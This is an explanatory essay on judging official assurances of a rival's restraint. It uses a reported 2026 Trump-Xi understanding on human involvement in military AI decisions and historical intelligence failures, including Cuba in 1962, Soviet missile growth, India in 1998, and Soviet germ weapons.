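# How far to trust official assurances that a rival will hold back on AI

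## What does an official assurance of restraint actually assert?

An official assurance of restraint is a public statement by a government official that another state will not pursue, deploy or use some capability. Restraint means choosing not to do something one is able to do. In the twentieth century, most such statements concerned nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and governments relied on them when deciding how much to spend on defences, whether to build the same weapon and whether to ratify a treaty. Officials have now begun to make them about artificial intelligence (AI). Wrongly believing an assurance may leave a government exposed, while wrongly dismissing one may lead it to rush a dangerous technology into service against a rival that was holding back.

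Before anyone can judge whether an assurance is true, they have to work out what the official claimed. That can be hard even when the official said it on television and the quotation is short.

### The statement of 20 November 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the presidents' view was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. In the same sentence, Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". While insisting that the understanding had nothing to do with competition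 between the two countries, he gave a third version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These wordings differ in reach. If a human must take part in any military decision, a person has to be involved when an AI system picks a patrol route or ranks targets. If the rule covers only major actions, both armies may leave to a machine whatever they class as minor, which might well include a strike by a single drone. The wording about launching is looser still, because a commander who orders an offensive has complied with it even if software then chooses every target. Bessent may have meant the same thing each time, but nobody listening could tell which version the presidents had agreed on, and a general would plan quite differently for each.

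"Involved" is just as broad. A general who weighs the evidence for an hour is involved in a decision, and so is an officer who approves a machine's recommendation every few seconds. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. The two have also yet to settle which operations count as major.

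Trump's own remarks were vaguer than Bessent's. On the day of the meeting he told NBC that he and Xi both thought some limits on AI, at least at a minimum, would be a good thing. When the interviewer asked what "minimum" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). That exchange was about limits on AI in general, so it does not prove that the two left the military terms undefined, but it gives little sign that they drafted terms carefully. On 20 November, the same day that Bessent described something already agreed, Trump spoke of something still to come, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or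 how they would apply.

The written accounts of the meeting give even less detail. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) draws on an account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This statement is broader than anything Bessent described because it covers all AI, but it is also much less specific because Xi named no military decision. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian paraphrase of the meeting, reports that Trump called for more cooperation on AI, farm products and energy, but attributes no view on military AI to him.

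The White House issued a fact sheet about the trip on 20 November, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), but VOA reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a joint declaration that day on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and that all three governments published similar versions of it. Newsbomb, a Greek site that printed the text, pointed out in *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) that the declaration did not mention AI. That omission is weak evidence against an understanding between Washington and Beijing, which would not naturally belong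 in a text with Moscow.

A better comparison is the November 2024 meeting in Lima between Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden. The White House then wrote that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement covered one decision about one class of weapon, and each government published it in its own name, so anyone could compare the two texts, which nobody can do with the Shenzhen understanding. Publication gives outsiders a fixed wording against which to compare a state's later conduct, but it does not create an obligation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin's remark that nobody would be forced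 to comply with the Shenzhen declaration.

### Pledge, relay, estimate and certification

Officials speak about a rival's restraint in four quite different ways, and they often slide from one to another.

A pledge is the rival's own promise, spoken or written. Xi's sentence about human control comes closest to a pledge of anything from Shenzhen, but it is phrased as a recommendation to both countries. All of Bessent's wordings also use "should". Two leaders can agree that something should never happen without either promising that his own forces will not do it.

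Bessent's statement relayed a pledge that he said Xi had made. It could turn out wrong because China breaks the pledge or because Xi never made it. Without a Chinese text on the same point, an outsider who later saw a Chinese weapon acting on its own could not tell which had happened. An official who relays a rival's pledge also adds no evidence, beyond the pledge itself, that the rival will keep it.

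Assurances tend to become stronger claims as people relay them. Bessent said that the presidents had "agreed" on a principle, but TechRadar's headline said that they both "believe" it, which is a claim about what Xi thinks.

An estimate is a formal judgment by intelligence agencies about something they cannot know directly. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, helped shape the American version. Kent (1994), in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, a collection of his essays, called estimating "what you do when you do not know". In the system he helped build, an interagency committee reviewed each estimate, and any agency could dissent from all or part of it, so readers could find out whether the agencies were divided. Analysts preparing an estimate can weigh a rival's promise against satellite photographs, budgets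 and intercepted messages. Estimates can still be wrong, as when Kent's board argued in September 1962 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba.

A certification is a formal statement, often required by law, that another state meets a stated condition. Typically, lawmakers write the condition and make something depend on it, such as foreign aid or an export licence, and a named official signs. Unlike a television interview, a certification has fixed wording and someone answerable for it. But the official answers only the question the lawmakers wrote, and has a reason to read it narrowly when much depends on the answer. If the question is whether a country possesses a weapon, the official can truthfully certify that it does not while its engineers are a week from assembling one.

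### Wanting, developing, possessing, deploying and using

The distinction between possessing a weapon and being about to possess it is one of several. Officials may say that a rival does not want, develop, possess, deploy or use a capability, such as software that lets a group of drones find and attack targets without human approval.

Even if there is excellent evidence that a country's leader dislikes the idea, his army may still develop the software, perhaps to learn how to defend against it or to keep the option in reserve. A country with no development programme could still buy or steal the software, since a program is far easier to copy than a missile. A country that does not possess the software today cannot deploy it today, but an assurance is about the future, and a country that already has the drones could load new software onto them quickly. Even a country that has not deployed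 a system might use one in a crisis, when engineers might send a prototype straight from the test range to the front.

Conversely, a country that has never used such software may still have deployed it, even on every drone it owns. With AI, the step from deployment to use can be especially short, because the same drone may be able to fly with human approval switched on or off.

Everything Bessent attributed to the two presidents concerns use, the last of these acts. He spoke of launching operations and of letting AI act autonomously. He did not say that China would refrain from developing, possessing or deploying autonomous weapons. He also made clear that the race would go on, telling CNBC, "We must stay ahead" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Both countries could build and field thousands of fully autonomous weapons and still keep to the Shenzhen understanding, so long as they did not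 let the weapons act alone in a major operation.

The five acts rest on an older distinction in intelligence work between capability and intention. Capability is what a state could do, and it usually leaves traces, such as factories, chip purchases and test flights. Intention is what its leaders mean to do, and they can change it in an afternoon without leaving such traces. According to the introduction to Kent's essays, the estimating system he built was better suited to military economics and Soviet force planning than to sudden shifts in the Soviet leadership. Claims about wanting and using are mostly claims about intention, so an assurance about use concerns what analysts find hardest to observe.

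Capability also matters because a state's failure to do something is no sign of restraint if the state cannot do it. In his interview, Bessent said that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own AI chips, as quoted by The Straits Times, though he did not connect this with restraint. To the extent that he was right, some of what China refrains from doing with AI it could not do anyway. A rival that lacks a capability will be able to act once it gets the missing part, so a government worried about that should watch supply chains and laboratories. If the rival is holding back by choice, its leaders could change their minds, and any warning signs would be in politics and military planning.

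A shortage of chips may not matter much for the kind of autonomy Bessent described. A drone that recognises a vehicle through its camera and attacks it needs far less computing power than a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. China could therefore be unable to match the best American models and still be able to let weapons act alone. In that case restraint would be a real choice, and the assurance would describe that choice. For the most advanced models, the chip shortage may be what holds China back, and an official could wrongly credit diplomacy.

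### How likely, and how well founded

Politicians tend to state assurances flatly, whereas intelligence analysts are supposed to say how sure they are. Analysts also have to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable they judge an event to be, and confidence (low, moderate or high) is how good they think the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are.

Kent's essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) recounts how his office wrote in 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The man was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the members of his own board, who had all approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from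 a 20% chance of an attack to an 80% chance. He proposed tying such words to numbers, so that "probable", for instance, would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points.

His successors eventually did much the same. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, has since 2015 included this scale:

| Terms | Chance that the event happens |
|---|---|
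| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Bessent's claim that China was "probably" years behind in chips doesn't specify a probability. Readers could take the same word from an analyst to mean a 55 to 80% chance, but Bessent wasn't bound by the rule that sets that range.

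Directive 203 also requires analysts to explain their confidence in the basis for a judgment, including the quality of their sources and the gaps in what they know. It does not let them put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers run the two together. So an estimate that is "highly likely" but held with "low confidence" needs two sentences. An invented one might read: "It is highly likely that over the next year China will keep a person in every decision to launch a major military operation. Our confidence in this judgment is low." (On the American scale the first phrase would have to be "very likely" or "highly probable".)

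Analysts can think a judgment is probably true and still have low confidence in their estimate. Suppose they put the chance at 85%, because commanders in most armies guard their authority to start an operation and nobody has seen China's commanders give it up. Suppose they also have only some public speeches and one informant whose access they cannot check, and have not seen the software in Chinese command posts. Then 85% is their best guess, but they know that the next good piece of evidence could change it a lot.

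Two estimates can give the same likelihood but rest on different amounts of evidence. Suppose the analysts' evidence is equivalent to watching China on 20 comparable occasions and seeing it hold back on 17 of them, which gives 17/20, or 85%. If they then learn of one breach, the figure falls to 17/21, or 81%. Now suppose their evidence is equivalent to only two such occasions, in the same proportion. The estimate is again 85% (1.7/2), but one breach lowers it to 57% (1.7/3). Directive 203 does not define confidence by a formula, and real evidence rarely comes in equal units, but an estimate based on little evidence can still change much more after one breach. An official who repeats only the sentence with "highly likely" in it is not lying, but his listeners cannot tell which kind of estimate they have been given.

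### Questions to put to an assurance

Bessent was well placed to know what the presidents had said, but he was also announcing the success of his own project. He is the lead American official on relations with China and had already met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up a dialogue on AI, as Mint reported. Before the trip, he had named keeping human judgment in control as one aim of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements.

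Which act does the assurance cover? For Shenzhen the answer is use, and perhaps only use in major operations.

As for how long the assurance lasts, Bessent said "always", but neither he nor Trump mentioned a fixed term, a review or a way of withdrawing. Understandings between leaders also tend to fade when one of them leaves office, and Biden left two months after Lima.

Bessent cited the presidents' conversation as evidence, and the reports of his interview mention no intelligence judgment about what China's forces actually do. Frudd wrote that The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, had asked the White House for more about the agreement and had received no answer when it published. Trump and Xi had agreed in September to create a channel through which the two governments could raise AI safety problems, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel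 would not by itself let either side inspect the other's command systems.

The wording of an assurance largely determines what evidence would show it to be false. If a government promises that humans will be involved in any military decision an AI makes, one documented strike in which no person took part would disprove it. If it promises only that no major operation will begin without a human, it could respond to the same evidence by saying that the operation was minor, or by identifying the officer who ordered it to begin.

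## When did forecasts that a rival would hold back prove wrong?

Some forecasts that a rival would hold back were specific enough to be proved wrong. American officials did not expect the Soviet Union to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 or to build as many missiles as the United States in the later 1960s, and they did not expect India to test a nuclear weapon in 1998, but all three happened. Israeli officials in 1973 and several European governments in 2022 also failed to expect an invasion. All these governments had spy planes or satellites, informants, and people who had studied the country for years, so they were not simply taking a rival's word.

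### Cuba, 1962

In late July 1962, Soviet ships began carrying arms to Cuba on a scale new to American analysts. On 19 September the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved a special estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They granted that the Soviet Union could gain "considerable military advantage" from putting medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles on the island. But they thought a submarine base was more likely, and called either move "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they understood it.

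Those conclusions included no numerical odds on the missiles, although Sherman Kent, whose office drafted them, wanted estimators to tie their words to numbers. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, summed up their thrust as "unlikely" but later in the essay recalled the wording as "highly unlikely". On today's American scale, the first phrase means roughly a chance above 20% and the second a chance below it. A president might well order more spy flights at the higher chance but not at the lower one.

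The analysts had two main reasons for their forecast. The weapons they could identify, such as anti-aircraft missiles, coastal-defence missiles and patrol boats, were suited to defending an island. And as far as they knew, the Soviet Union had never stationed ballistic missiles abroad, even in Eastern Europe. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would almost certainly expect a dangerous American reaction if they put the first ones in Cuba.

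The analysts also had many reports of missiles, but they had learned to distrust them. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review written weeks after the crisis, Lehman (1962) counted 211 intelligence reports of missile activity on the island from before 1962. All of them were false or described something else. Some informants had reported intercontinental missiles before Moscow had sent Castro any weapons.

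No agency dissented from the estimate, so it appeared unanimous, but John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed. He was on his honeymoon on the French Riviera. In August he had told President John F. Kennedy and his advisers several times that he suspected missiles. The new anti-aircraft batteries were not guarding airfields, so he concluded that they were there to keep American spy planes from seeing something else. He repeated the argument by cable on 10 September. On 20 September, after reading the estimate's conclusions, he added that Moscow might take unexpected risks to get a missile base, because a base would be valuable to trade in other disputes.

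Kent put McCone's view to his own staff before the estimate went out. Absher, who was one of the two Latin America analysts in Kent's office at the time, recalls in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009) that Kent asked each person in the room by name, and nobody sided with McCone. Kent said they could not tell the president to expect missiles just because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was "a son of a bitch", since the president already knew that.

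Khrushchev had decided in May to put missiles in Cuba, against the advice of his foreign minister, who told him that they would cause a political explosion in the United States. On 10 June the Soviet leadership approved a plan to send 40 missiles, with others in reserve, and about 50,000 troops. By Absher's account, the 40 would have doubled the number of Soviet nuclear missiles able to reach the American mainland. Lehman worked out that the first large pieces of missile equipment probably landed on 7 or 8 September, and that trucks had brought them to the launch sites near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, by about the 17th. The agencies approved their forecast two days later.

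A spy plane might have spotted the convoys, but no American aircraft flew over the interior of Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, feared that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would shoot one down, particularly after a Taiwanese U-2 was lost over China on 8 September. Bad weather also interfered with flights. Absher writes that many of his colleagues did not know about the gap and assumed that pilots had searched the interior and found nothing.

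McCone came home in late September, saw a map of the areas the planes had covered, and pressed for flights over the interior. By then agents' reports had pointed to San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, and on 14 October a U-2 photographed medium-range missiles there. Four days later the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) estimated that at least 16 could be fired within 18 hours of an order. It also identified longer-range missile sites that would probably be working in December.

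#### Kent's defence and Smith's reply

Kent admitted that his office had reached the wrong conclusion, but he denied that it had reasoned badly. The CIA's inspector general later found only eight reports that might have pointed to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, and none had reached Washington by 19 September. Without direct evidence, his staff relied on Khrushchev's record of caution. They correctly judged that putting missiles in Cuba would be a blunder. Kennedy reacted as they had expected, and Khrushchev had to remove the missiles. "We missed the Soviet decision", Kent wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He argued that no method can reliably predict when an opponent is about to make one. He also rejected predicting the worst every time, because policymakers would soon stop listening or would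 become frightened and do something drastic.

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replied in the same CIA journal 43 years later. He argued mainly that the estimate depended on the unexamined assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. If the analysts had stated this assumption, they might have qualified the forecast, and Washington might have told Moscow more plainly what it would not accept. They also failed to see that Khrushchev thought the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles were ready to fire. Smith says the analysts imagined the Soviet leader as, in effect, a Western rational actor who happened to speak Russian, which intelligence officers call mirror-imaging.

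Kent's strongest point is that, given the evidence his staff had on 19 September, predicting missiles would have been a guess. His appeal to the Soviet record is weaker. Lehman pointed out that a month earlier Moscow had let its own crews take six submarines on war patrols for Indonesia, which was then close to fighting the Netherlands, an American ally. That was a much smaller gamble than Cuba, but it broke the pattern the estimate relied on. Lehman also thought the analysts had given too little weight to the speed of the build-up, which already looked nothing like ordinary Soviet military aid.

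Even if Khrushchev was making a mistake, as Kent believed, that does little to excuse the forecast, because Kennedy needed to know what Khrushchev would do, whether or not it was wise. The gamble may also have been less foolish than Kent thought. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles with an understanding that American ones would probably leave Turkey afterwards.

McCone had no better evidence than Kent, and one correct hunch doesn't establish a reliable method. Smith cites scholars who saw no interesting general lesson in it. But McCone's reasoning did lead to something the government could check. If the batteries were there to blind the spy planes, the time to take photographs was before the batteries were working. He was asking for only a few flights, and they were worth making even if he was probably wrong.

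### The Soviet missile force, 1965

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert McNamara* (1986) that he had not expected the missiles either. In April 1965, still in office under Lyndon Johnson, he gave the public a much broader reassurance, telling *U.S. News & World Report* that nothing indicated Moscow was "seeking to develop a strategic nuclear force as large as ours". *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), by the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, quotes the remark in a footnote. The article compares a decade of official forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

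Taken literally, McNamara's statement described the evidence, not Soviet intentions. But when a defence secretary says he sees no sign of something, most readers will conclude that it isn't happening.

The intelligence agencies supported his view. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no evidence that Moscow was trying even to match American numbers, though the agencies also thought it unwilling to accept inferiority and likely to make up the difference by other means. In October 1964 they went further, stating in a *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet strategic forces that they did not believe the Soviet Union aimed to match the United States in intercontinental missiles and bombers. They gave two reasons: such a build-up would strain the Soviet economy, and Soviet leaders knew that the United States would detect it and build at least as many weapons in reply.

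In 1965 US intelligence agencies issued an update, *Memorandum to Holders of National Intelligence Estimate 11–8–64*, because new evidence showed the Soviet Union starting missile silos faster than they had estimated. They had identified about 125 new silos, all begun since January 1964, while the Soviet Union had previously started at most about 90 launchers in one year. Even so, the agencies thought it too early to change their forecast of 400 to 700 intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers over the next five years.

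Air Force intelligence dissented and predicted 600 to 900 Soviet launchers by mid-1970. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1965), most agencies predicted 500 to 1,000 launchers by 1975. The Air Force predicted at least 1,000, while the Navy and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought even 1,000 was too high. The Soviet force passed 1,000 in about 1969, so the Air Force had been closest, although its forecast for 1970 was also too low. But it had been among the more alarmed agencies when Washington overestimated Soviet missiles a few years earlier, which gave other officials a reason to discount its view.

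The Soviet Union had 224 ICBM launchers in service when the agencies wrote that forecast. By mid-1967 it had 570, according to Wohlstetter. In January 1968 McNamara's department reported that the force had grown from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967, and predicted that growth would slow. It slowed much less than the department expected. When the two governments agreed to freeze their ICBM forces in 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers built or under construction, and the United States had 1,054.

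U.S. intelligence agencies had two reasons for expecting Soviet restraint. One was that they expected the United States to build more missiles if the Soviet force caught up. They were wrong about this, as the United States had stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles and did not add more when the Soviet Union caught up.

#### Wohlstetter's comparison

Wohlstetter tested the common belief at the time that American officials habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove the arms race. He went through the statements that the defence secretary sent to Congress each year from 1962 and collected every long-range prediction whose date had arrived by mid-1972, except those that mostly counted launchers already under construction. That gave him 51 predictions, nearly all with a high and a low figure. The actual Soviet force exceeded the middle of the range in 49 cases and even the high figure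 in 42.

| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Average prediction as a share of the actual force | Average predicted growth as a share of actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | not given |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | not given |

*Averages use the middle of each predicted range. Source: Wohlstetter.*

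The last column is more revealing because it leaves out missiles that satellites had already counted. Suppose the Soviet Union has 500 launchers built or begun, and officials predict it will have 670, but it ends up with 1,000. They predicted two-thirds of the total but only a third of the growth, since they expected 170 more launchers and the Soviets added 500. The officials' actual ICBM forecasts were about that accurate.

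The forecasts also did not improve with time. In February 1962, McNamara's department predicted that the Soviet Union would have 350 to 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967, and the actual number, 570, fell within that range. Later forecasters had better satellites and predicted less far ahead, but their forecasts were mostly too low.

*Foreign Policy* magazine printed several replies alongside Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974). Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, an arms-control advocate, accused him of picking the one measure that suited him. They wrote that, over the same years, officials had expected the Soviet Union to improve its missiles' accuracy and fit them with several separately aimed warheads sooner than it did, and to build more missile defences than it did. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, recalled a forecast that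 Moscow would have some 2,000 long-range interceptors. It ended up with fewer than 100. He suggested that the forecast had helped to make itself wrong, because the United States responded to it with multiple warheads and Soviet planners then dropped a defence that could no longer cope with them.

These replies weaken the claim that the United States underestimated Soviet power in general. The 51 predictions also overlap. A single statement often gave figures for several future years, and the same missing silos made all of them too low, so 49 misses out of 51 is much weaker evidence than it looks. It is still hard to dispute that the predictions were too low. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, a later official history, found that the agencies' own estimates of ICBM launchers had been too low by about as many as they had been too high in the previous decade.

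Even so, McNamara's assurance was wrong if "as large as ours" refers to the number of missiles. It held up better if he meant warheads, as the United States was still well ahead in 1972 because it had begun putting several on each missile.

He may also have been right when he spoke. According to the official history, Khrushchev held down military spending until his colleagues removed him in October 1964, and his successors abandoned that restraint. The agencies noted in 1965 that Soviet planners might not yet have set clear goals for the 1970s. But Moscow began many of the new silos while Khrushchev was still in charge. Perhaps nobody in the Kremlin had yet decided, as of April 1965, to match the United States, even though the new silos would make it possible.

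### India, 1998

Before India's election of early 1998, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, promised in print to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". India had tested one device in 1974 and none since. The BJP won the most seats, and its coalition partners accepted the promise as part of their joint programme. Atal Bihari Vajpayee became prime minister on 19 March. On 11 May he announced that India had set off three nuclear devices under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, which was how the US government learned of the tests. India set off two more on 13 May.

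In 1998 American officials wrongly assumed that the BJP would drop its bold promise once in office, as parties elsewhere often do. Vajpayee led a fragile coalition, and an American law would impose heavy sanctions on India if it tested a nuclear weapon. His government had also announced a defence review, which seemed to put any decision some way off. This error is harder to quote than those over Cuba and the Soviet missile force because it was mostly a working assumption, not a published forecast. According to CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American analysts in the Cold War also assumed their judgments of Soviet intentions more often than they stated them.

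A recent success also reassured officials in Washington. In late 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, the US ambassador confronted the Indian government with the evidence, and no test followed. But Indian engineers learned from the episode what the satellites could see. In 1998 they did much of the work at night and put equipment back in its usual place before morning.

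Vajpayee gave the order in early April, within weeks of taking office. Around the same time, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, wrote to President Bill Clinton to warn that India was preparing to go nuclear. Sharif was right, but as the leader of India's chief rival, he would have had reason to raise the alarm even if India had no such plans. American satellites photographed activity at the site in the last hours before the explosions, according to press accounts at the time, but analysts did not act on the pictures in time.

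George Tenet, the CIA's director, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to find out what had gone wrong. On 2 June, Jeremiah told reporters that intelligence officials and policymakers had assumed from the start that the BJP "would behave as we behave". He also found that the agencies had too few human sources in India and collected more pictures than their analysts could study. He recommended that the agencies bring in outside experts to challenge their assumptions when a country went through a big change, such as the election of a new kind of government.

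Jeremiah acknowledged causes other than the assumption. He said the Indians had hidden their work well and had largely built the programme themselves, which left analysts few foreign models to compare it with. But officials who think a test is unlikely also have less reason to keep a satellite and a team of analysts on the site, so they see less evidence that might change their minds.

Earlier Indian leaders had kept the nuclear option open for more than two decades without testing again, so most forecasts of continued restraint in those years would have been correct. After the BJP's promise, that record was no longer a good guide to what Vajpayee would do, though he might still have broken the promise.

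### Egypt in 1973 and Russia in 2022

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would not attack until he had long-range bombers or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, because Egypt had lost badly to Israel's air force in 1967. It also believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt. On 5 October 1973, Egyptian troops were massed along the Suez Canal, supposedly for an exercise. The analysts listed the warning signs but still rated the chance of war as low. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon.

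Sadat had decided about a year earlier to fight with the weapons he had. He planned to cross the canal, hold a narrow strip under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and then rely on diplomacy. He did not need the bombers for that. In the first days of October a young Israeli intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, had argued that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass his reports on. A highly placed Egyptian source warned the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, only on the night before the war. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, later blamed the analysts' attachment to their theory. They had some excuse, because in the spring Israel had partly mobilised, at considerable cost, against a feared attack that the head of military intelligence had correctly maintained was not coming.

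In the winter of 2021–22, allied governments disagreed about what Russia intended to do with its troops near Ukraine. American and British agencies warned from November that Russia might invade, and on 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to do it. French and German officials could see the troops, and Washington had shared a good deal of its intelligence with them, but many thought that Putin was bluffing or would settle for something smaller. When Russia invaded on 24 February, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv and had to leave by road.

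General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* soon afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would take a monstrous toll on Russia and that Putin had other options. They were right about the toll. American agencies correctly predicted the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and it did not fall. The French had in some ways judged the war better than the Americans, but they wrongly concluded from the expected toll that Putin would not invade.

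### Right about the cost, wrong about the choice

In the other cases too, the forecasters correctly identified a bad consequence for the rival. Kent's staff foresaw the American reaction that forced Khrushchev to back down. The United States did impose sanctions on India. Israel did beat the Egyptian army, though Egypt later recovered the Sinai through negotiations. The Soviet missile programme partly fits, since the wider military build-up eventually ruined the Soviet economy, according to the CIA's official history. In every case, the forecasters went wrong by assuming that the consequence would be enough to stop the rival, who either expected to avoid it or thought the gain was worth it.

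Khrushchev, Sadat and Vajpayee had all made up their minds before the forecasts about them failed, so an informant close enough to any of them could have exposed the error. But no informant could have helped McNamara if Soviet leaders had not yet decided how many missiles they wanted. Any assurance meant to last faces the same problem, because an official can describe a rival's current intentions accurately and still mislead everyone who relies on the description three years later.

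More evidence would have helped much more in some cases than in others. The Cuba estimate was issued during a gap in reconnaissance flights, and photographs settled the question within a day or so of the flights resuming. In 1965, by contrast, analysts could count the new silos but did not revise their long-range forecast. In 1973 and 2022 the troops were visible, and people disagreed about their purpose.

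The forecasters also had very different amounts of time to recover. Kennedy learned of the missiles while some of the sites were still unfinished, and could choose between a blockade, an air strike and negotiation. McNamara's successors had years to notice that the Soviet Union was still building silos. Clinton found out about the Indian tests after they had happened and could only punish India for them.

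All five errors were discovered because the rival's actions were obvious from camera images, seismometer readings or attacks on soldiers. A failure of the Shenzhen understanding might be much harder to see. If China or the United States launched a major operation without human involvement, it could look from the outside exactly like one a general had ordered.

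## What happened when a rival promised restraint and officials vouched for it?

The forecasters who were wrong about Cuba and India had to work out a rival's plans mostly for themselves. When a rival gives its word, officials must decide whether to vouch for it in public. American officials faced that decision after the Soviet Union promised to give up germ weapons, Pakistan denied that it was building a nuclear bomb, and Syria promised to surrender its poison gas. They faced it again in 2015, when China's president made two promises on the same day, one about hacking and one about reefs in the South China Sea. All four governments broke their word, though China seems to have partly kept one promise for a year or two. American officials' statements about these promises ranged from open accusations of cheating to a claim of complete success.

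### The Soviet Union and germ weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention as soon as it opened for signature in April 1972. Members of the treaty, which took effect in 1975, promise never to develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins for use as weapons. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medicines, and used it to hide a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax.

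The treaty gave nobody a right to inspect. A government that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members may also keep germs for peaceful purposes, such as testing vaccines, so anthrax in a Soviet laboratory would not by itself have proved a breach. American officials accepted these terms without really vouching for Moscow. President Richard Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. That view probably made an unchecked promise easier to accept.

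In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, a city in the Urals with a military biological facility. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive, a library of declassified documents. When reports of the deaths reached the West, Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Time's *New report on germ research* explained that infected meat causes intestinal anthrax, but the symptoms looked more like the deadlier form caused by inhaling spores. A doctor with access to the bodies could have settled the matter, but Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners and the KGB had taken the hospital records.

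In 1984 the Reagan administration correctly told Congress that the Soviet Union was running an offensive germ programme in violation of the treaty. But the administration had damaged its credibility by also accusing the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons, known as yellow rain, for attacks on villagers in Southeast Asia. Several scientists argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, also found the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk plausible after hearing Soviet doctors present it. Newspaper readers in the 1980s therefore saw officials and a respected independent expert disagree, when neither had been able to examine the evidence.

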